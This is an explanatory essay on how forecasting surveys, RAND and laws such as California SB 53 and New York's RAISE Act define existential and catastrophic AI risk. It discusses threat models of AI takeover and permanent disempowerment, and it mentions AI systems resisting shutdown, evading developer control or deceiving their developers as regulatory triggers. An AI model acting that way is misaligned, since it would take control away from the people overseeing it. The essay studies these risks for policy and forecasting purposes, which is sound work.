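The institute also asked participants when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' 2450. If a date means that displacement is more likely than not by then, the typical concerned participant put the chance of displacement by 2045 above 50 percent, but the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only about 20 percent. Much of the difference must come from futures in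 which AI is in charge but the criteria for existential catastrophe are not met. Some participants said that such futures need not be bad, so the answers don't show how many of these futures people would regard as ruined.

The researchers had included AI takeover because some participants wanted to discuss it, and they called their wording highly imperfect. People might deliberately hand decisions to AI advisers and be glad they had. Greenblatt suggested saying that AI systems have taken over if they could easily kill or torture humans should they want to. Whether they could is a question of fact, though a hard one. But he thought the definition would also have to require that people either had not intended these systems to succeed them, or had intended it but would later think that better-aligned systems would have been much better. He regretted that the wording had to be so complicated.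 The second condition also brings back a value judgement, though the people who appointed the successors would make it, not the person judging the forecast.

### The same people asked about other outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, the institute ran a further survey on long-term outcomes. It asked about several kinds of extinction and about two less extreme results of AI: the human population falling to less than half its 2023 level, and people's average rating of their own lives dropping below 4 out of 10.

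Both can be observed, but the second comes much closer to measuring value. It would include a miserable dictatorship in which nobody had died and the economy was growing. It would miss a contented population that had permanently lost control of its future, and a dictatorship whose subjects were too frightened to give honest ratings.

The table shows the two groups' medians for each outcome. "Any severe outcome" means extinction, the fall in population or the fall in life evaluation.

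| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Concerned | Concerned figure divided by skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any severe outcome by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any severe outcome in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The same two groups answered every question, so differences within a column come from the questions, not the choice of respondents. The skeptics' figure rises more than sixtyfold from the first row to the third, while the concerned group's less than doubles. Many skeptics expected serious trouble but thought it very hard to kill everyone, or thought that civilisation would collapse and then recover, so the first row alone would give the false impression that they expected AI to go well.

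The skeptics were more worried about one outcome. They gave a 4 percent chance that human misuse of AI would cause the large fall in life evaluation by 2100, compared with 2 percent for the concerned participants.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that disagreement shrank when they asked about a wider set of outcomes and a longer period, which is true of the ratios in the last column. In percentage points, however, the gap by 2100 grew from about 20 for existential catastrophe to 31 for mass death and 27 for any severe outcome. It fell to 10 only for the thousand-year period. Ratios seem more informative for such small probabilities, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might care more about the gap in percentage points.

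The two groups also disagree about timing, which the thousand-year figures don't show. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100 and only 3 percent on the following century. The skeptics put 12 percent on the century after 2100 and 20 percent on the eight centuries after that. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40 percent, not 30, because medians need not add up. A definition with a deadline of 2100 therefore makes the skeptics look less worried than an otherwise identical definition without a deadline.

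### Experts, superforecasters and one in six

The 2023 project followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Longterm Wiki, over 200 experts and skilled forecasters took part, and they considered biological threats, climate change and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The tournament used two observable outcomes. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

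| Respondent | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 12% | 3% |
| Median superforecaster | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for catastrophe is 4 times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' is 5.6 times theirs. The experts' figure is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 8 times for extinction. So in this tournament, the figures depended roughly as much on whom the organisers asked as on which outcome they asked about.

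The choice of respondents can affect forecasts more than the definition does. The skeptics' 2023 forecast was 0.12 percent, less than a third of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction alone the year before, even though the 2023 criteria also include permanent collapse, which should make forecasts higher. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, but the institute had chosen them from the tournament's participants partly because their forecasts for extinction were low.

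In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, or about 17 percent. He may be far more pessimistic than the tournament's superforecasters, but his figure is not directly comparable with theirs. His covers every cause together, while those in the table are for AI alone. It also includes futures in which people survive under a permanent tyranny or never recover from a collapse, which the tournament's extinction question excludes unless almost everyone dies. The tournament's catastrophe question also leaves out some of these futures, but it includes a pandemic that kills 15 percent of people and is followed by recovery within a generation, which Ord would not call an existential catastrophe.

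Adding up the tournament's risks from all causes would still not give an estimate of what Ord was estimating. Someone would have to ask the superforecasters his question, or ask him theirs, to find out how much of the difference comes from disagreement about the world.

### Asking about the value of the future

Bensinger's 2021 survey asked directly about value. He sent it to people who researched long-term AI topics at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, and 44 responded. His two questions asked about the future being worth "drastically less" than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical AI safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

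The median answer was 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second, and the mean answer to the second was about 40 percent. The same people answered both questions, and the outcome was the same in both, so the difference comes from the cause given in each question. Someone might expect AI systems to go wrong but doubt that more research would have prevented it.

These answers are much higher than most of the forecasts above, but the wider definition is only one possible reason. Neither question had a deadline, people could read "drastically less" in different ways, and nearly everyone who answered worked on the problem.

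An earlier survey is a better comparison because it covered a similar population and also used a value-based definition. It had 75 respondents, mostly from organisations concerned with AI or existential risk, and quoted Bostrom's 2013 definition. The median estimated probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. For the next 50 years, the median was 5 percent.

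This survey's median was only a third of the median for Bensinger's second question. One would expect it to be higher, because the survey included catastrophes caused by the misuse of AI, and even futures in which humanity survived but fell permanently and drastically short by using the technology poorly.

One of the people who ran the earlier survey suggested that the wording might matter even though the two outcomes were supposed to be nearly the same. "Existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than a future worth drastically less than it could have been. Some respondents may also have read the term as meaning extinction, despite the definition they were given. If so, they answered a question about an event instead of the question about value that the researchers meant to ask.

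The respondents differed too. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. MIRI's staff were unusually pessimistic, with a median of 70 percent on his second question. But they can't explain the whole difference, because the median was still 26 percent when Bensinger left out MIRI's staff and everyone who had not named an employer.

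He also noticed that his survey asked respondents to state a probability, while the earlier one had them choose from a list that began at 0.0001 percent. Fourteen of the options were below 10 percent and only two were above 90, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Such an effect wouldn't depend on the definition of existential risk, and it could distort a survey about extinction just as easily.

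Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed, because the two surveys changed all of them at once. In their study of attitudes to extinction, Schubert and colleagues asked members of the same public different versions of one question. Doing the same with "extinction", "existential catastrophe" and "drastically less value" would give us a much better idea of how the definition affects people's answers.

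### When the criteria are exact

Observable criteria also have problems. Participants in the 2023 project considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070, then said how such growth would change their estimate of existential catastrophe from AI. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference.

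One concerned participant put the risk at 60 percent if such growth happened and about 14 percent if it did not, reasoning that useful AI and dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Another put it at 1 percent with the growth and about 20 percent without it. This participant had noticed that the resolution criteria for measuring output excluded anything produced by AI that humans did not control, so growth of 15 percent would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

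The same clause would have mattered a great deal in the definition of existential catastrophe. In Greenblatt's scenarios, output stays high because AI systems keep producing. If only output under human control counted, the total might fall below $1 trillion a year in some of those takeovers, which would then qualify as existential catastrophes.

One of the skeptics worried about the rule for what AI "causes". He expected AI to be involved in almost everything by the end of the century, so he found it hard to imagine a disaster, other than an asteroid strike, that would have happened without it. A nuclear war might count as caused by AI if AI had shifted the balance of power beforehand. On this reading, forecasts of catastrophe from AI include much of the risk other people would list under war or engineered disease.

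Two people can also read the same criteria and picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. A person who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless incident that only technically qualifies. They would give very different estimates of the risk if an AI did resist, even if they would react the same way to any particular incident.

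More time to think can also change the answers. The project's concerned participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they had about ten minutes for the question, and 17 percent when they spent about an hour on a slightly reworded version. After that hour, one of them gave 90 percent and another gave 6.

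People can give contradictory answers to separate questions. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the answers to two questions implied that human extinction was more likely than the death of 95 percent of people. That is impossible if the questions cover the same deaths over the same period, since extinction would kill the 95 percent too. People gave these inconsistent probabilities even though both outcomes were observable.

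Asking about each outcome separately, instead of asking for a single total, would avoid some of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and says that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. It gives no probabilities, but if forecasters estimated each outcome and how far they overlap, readers could leave out any they did not regard as catastrophic. This would help with Greenblatt's peaceful takeover, which only some people would include. Collapse and disempowerment would still need resolution criteria. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as the permanent loss of "meaningful influence" over civilisation's path, and someone would have to decide how much influence is meaningful.

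A panel of experts could decide whether a forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. One question was about which of several scenarios would best match the state of AI in 2030. No instrument can measure that, so the experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario when the time came. On average, they expected 23 percent to choose the "rapid" one. The institute first reported this as though it were the probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after critics objected. The predicted share can be quite different from the probability. If every expert were sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 percent even if none of them thought rapid progress had a 23 percent chance of happening.

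The institute could ask about an "unrecoverable dystopia" in the same way, by having people forecast what share of a panel would say the world had become one. The votes would be easy to count, but forecasters would have to predict the panel's values as well as the state of the world. A low forecast might mean only that forecasters expected the panel to be easily satisfied.

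## Definitions in law and policy

Legislators face much the same problem as people who write forecasting questions, but their wording can also decide who has to publish a safety plan or pay a fine. The US Congress defined "existential risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of a defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the risk of anything "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". These definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

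The first definition is empirical, apart from questions about who counts as human. The second is partly evaluative. It specifies no death toll or sum of money, and judging whether an event has set civilisation back requires some view of what counts as progress. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), covered events that would "harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. The final text omits "destroy", which probably makes little difference, since destroying civilisation would also harm it.

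Congress defined a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", more loosely. It includes threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and the wording doesn't require the failure to be worldwide. Read literally, the definition could cover a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a month, even though nobody would expect such an attack to end humanity.

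Loose wording does little harm in these definitions because they determine what officials study and don't expose anyone to a penalty. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency had to assess global catastrophic risk and report to Congress within a year, and must report again every ten years.

### How RAND applied the Act

The research organisation RAND carried out the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, which published it around the end of October 2024. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. Its summary table lists human extinction among the most significant consequences of only two of the six, nuclear war and asteroid or comet impacts.

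They interpreted existential risk more broadly than Congress's narrow definition, to include well-being and stable institutions as well as deaths. They did this because people disagree about whether humanity would still exist if, for example, everyone uploaded their minds to computers or lost their free will to some manipulative force. Doubts about uploaded minds are a reason to spell out who counts as human, but they don't explain why institutions belong in a definition that mentions only extinction.

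The wider reading has better support in the case of global catastrophic risk. Congress defined a "catastrophic incident" to include severe disruption of the economy, national morale or government functions. Willis and colleagues therefore assessed four kinds of consequences:

- deaths within a few years, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more"
- damage to the ecosystems that people depend on
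- disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, which means losses in such things as health and people's control over their environment.

Their scales for the last three also include how much of the world is affected and for how long, up to "centuries or more". They took the idea of human capability from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, called it the hardest of the four to define, and did not try to measure it precisely.

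Willis and colleagues at RAND argue that deaths alone cannot show whether something is a catastrophe, because a disaster might kill few people and still bring civil society to a halt. They also criticise the common threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both would qualify if the threshold applied to every cause of death. They infer that people who use the threshold mean it to cover only sudden, new events. A threshold limited in this way leaves out harm that builds up slowly, which the RAND team wanted to include.

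They also wanted an approach acceptable both to utilitarians and to people who care more about the harm that vulnerable people already suffer. They borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same arrangements for their own reasons. Assessing four kinds of harm separately helps because nobody has to say how many deaths are as bad as a century without self-government. But anyone with a limited budget will eventually have to make that kind of comparison.

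The approach works least well for an AI takeover. Willis and colleagues list "human disempowerment" among the possible consequences of AI. But in their chapter on AI, they write that even if people lost control of an extremely capable system, it would be unclear how a catastrophe would follow. They ask what the system would have to do to count as a global catastrophic risk. Permanently running the world in people's place would be enough under their own fourth measure, because people would have lost control over their environment. They also wrote in 2024 that there was no compelling evidence that such a takeover could happen within 30 years. Whether a takeover could happen in that time is a separate question from whether it would be a catastrophe.

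### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislators used numbers. Their law on advanced AI, SB 53, dates from 29 September 2025 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

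- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and a fall in a company's share value does not count as lost property.

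Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and then follow it. If they don't, or if they fail to report a serious incident, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The threshold therefore mainly determines what companies have to plan for before anyone is hurt.

New York's legislators have moved towards the same model. Their original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. They later replaced that text with a version that uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and also addresses "catastrophic risk", according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January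 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

The casualty figures are somewhat arbitrary. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, while the final law uses 50. Both figures are far below the scale of an existential catastrophe. The forecasting tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is now about 800 million people, or 16 million times the figure in the final law.

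California's legislators did not claim to define existential risk, and a low threshold makes sense for their purpose. Any incident that killed everyone would also kill more than 50 people, so lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to 50 adds smaller disasters without excluding any violent existential catastrophe. Most of these smaller disasters will have nothing to do with humanity's long-term future. For example, a cyberattack could destroy $1.1 billion of property that the owners replace within a few years.

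### Why legislators count deaths and dollars

People need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. A company can plan how many computing operations it will use, and an auditor can examine its records. Neither could tell whether a rule covering "models that might destroy most of humanity's potential" applied to a particular model.

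A value-based rule would also be hard to prove in court. Suppose the Attorney General sued a company for failing to report a risk to most of the future's expected value. The state would have to show how good the future was likely to be, and the company could bring a philosopher to testify that it was not likely to be good at all. A death toll leaves much less to argue about. (It still leaves something, because "foreseeable" and "material" have no numbers attached. The parties could agree that 60 deaths would be enough and still disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of them was material.)

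A penalty for causing an existential catastrophe would be useless, because there would be no courts after human extinction, and after a permanent seizure of power, the people who seized it would control the courts. Legislators therefore have to attach duties to earlier events that officials can observe, such as training a large model or discovering that one has deceived its developer.

Citizens who disagree about values also have to live under the same laws. A total utilitarian and someone who cares only about people now alive can both accept a law against killing 50 people, but they might not both accept one that fined a company for delaying the settlement of space. *Democratising Risk* similarly criticises letting a small group's idea of the good future guide public policy. A law based on deaths and property damage still favours some values over others, but nearly everyone shares those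 values to some extent.

### A seizure of power in which nobody dies

Suppose a small group inside one government uses obedient AI systems to take control of every country. Nobody dies, people keep their homes and savings, and shops stay open. But no one outside the group will ever again have a say in how the world is run, and nobody can remove the group. Many people who worry about existential risk would call this an existential catastrophe.

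A takeover that permanently ends self-government does not meet Congress's definition of existential risk if humanity survives. It probably does meet the definition of global catastrophic risk, but only because that definition is evaluative. The permanent loss of self-government seems to "set back human civilization", but someone who thought that the new rulers would govern better than the old ones could deny this without getting any fact wrong.

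In the RAND framework, "societal instability" seems like the wrong description of a regime that will last forever. Reduced human capability fits much better, because the loss would be global and last for centuries or more, but Willis and colleagues found this measure the hardest to define.

The takeover does not count under SB 53 because it causes no casualties or property loss. It would probably not count even if the group confiscated $2 billion, because the AI systems are doing what their users want, under human supervision, and so are not evading control. Unless they helped with one of the listed kinds of weapon, they have done none of the three things in the definition. If the group belongs to the US federal government and has made its actions lawful, the exclusion for lawful federal activity also applies. New York's original definition of "critical harm" would not have covered a takeover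 without casualties or large property losses either.

California's legislators were evidently worried about loss of control, since the findings at the start of SB 53 list it next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. But under the definition that is supposed to put this concern into practice, loss of control counts only if it might lead to casualties or lost property in a single incident. The definition therefore excludes a peaceful and permanent loss of control, even though that fits the concern in the findings.

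### From a value to a legal trigger

Legislators could take the middle course that Greaves describes and write a factual definition covering the events they think most likely to meet a value-based one. This would define what she calls a "nearby concept" rather than translate the original, so explaining why the subject matters would still require the value-based concept.

Statutes are well suited to this, because legislators can put their reasons in the findings and their factual tests in the definitions. For the seizure of power, the work might go in four steps. (The rule and all the figures are invented.)

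1. Start with the concept. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.
2. Choose a scenario that seems likely to cause such a loss. Here, a small group uses AI to replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need, and takes power permanently.
3. Find an indicator, which is something observable that would change before the scenario was complete. One possibility is the smallest number of people who could together direct most of a country's armed force. Today they would need many thousands of others to obey them. If machines did the fighting, a dozen people might be enough.
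4. Set a trigger. Before a government uses any AI system that would bring this number below 1,000, it must notify the legislature. It must then wait for an independent inspector to check the figure and for the legislature to vote.

The trigger contains no value words, so two inspectors with opposite views of the government could examine the same chain of command and reach the same figure. The rule also applies while a legislature can still refuse.

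But drafters can make mistakes at every step. The scenario they choose depends on their own moral and factual beliefs, so someone who thinks life under the regime would be fairly good, or that every regime eventually falls, will think the rule addresses the wrong danger.

The indicator could miss the scenario if AI-written propaganda persuaded 50,000 soldiers to support the takeover, because the group would still depend on all of them and the number would stay far above 1,000. The trigger could also apply where there is little danger. A country with 600 police officers and no army would already be below 1,000, so it would have to hold a vote before buying almost any automated security system.

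These mistakes add up. Suppose the person drafting the rule thinks 60 percent of the risk of permanent tyranny comes from this scenario. She expects the indicator to fall below 1,000 in time in 70 percent of those cases, and inspectors to notice in 80 percent of the cases where it does. The rule would then give warning of

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336,

or about a third of the risk. A colleague who thinks only 20 percent of the risk comes from this scenario would get 0.112, or about a ninth. They would agree every time about whether the trigger had been met, but they would differ by a factor of three about how much protection it gives.

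A government could also manipulate the indicator. To avoid the vote, it could keep 1,000 officers on the payroll with a formal right to refuse orders, and dismiss any who used that right. The number would look safe but would no longer measure whether the leaders needed anyone's cooperation.

California's legislators seem to have expected attempts to get around the law's thresholds. The law counts operations from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 operations by splitting the work between them. It also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. A developer can still stay below the computing threshold by training a model with slightly less computing power.

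Keeping the value-based concept in a law's findings helps when the trigger misses a threat. Legislators who learned that a takeover could happen through propaganda could see that it threatened the same kind of loss, and write a second indicator for it. A court could use the findings to interpret an unclear word, and SB 53 tells courts to interpret the law liberally to carry out its purposes. But no court could interpret "more than 50 people" to include a takeover that harmed nobody, so the legislature would have to change the text.

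The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 might be slow to change. The law's yearly review must cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply, but it doesn't have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

Policymakers can use different definitions for different purposes. Broad wording is reasonable in a law that commissions research, where a mistake would mainly lead to an unnecessary study. A law that imposes penalties needs something closer to a numerical threshold. Even then, crossing the threshold works better as a reason to pause and investigate than as grounds for an automatic ban, which would repeat maxipok's mistake of ignoring every loss below it.

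| Definition | Agreement | Coverage | Measurability | Openness to revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a death toll | High, even among people with different values | Misses tyranny and other losses without deaths | Good for deaths, though nobody could confirm extinction | Easy to change the number, but the definition gives no reason for choosing another |
| Lost expected value | Low unless people share values and probabilities | Widest | Poor | Covers new scenarios without redrafting |
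| Factual triggers based on a value-based concept | High about whether a trigger has been met, lower about whether it matters | Only the scenarios the drafters chose | Fairly good until people start to game the indicator | Needs regular redrafting, with the concept as a guide |
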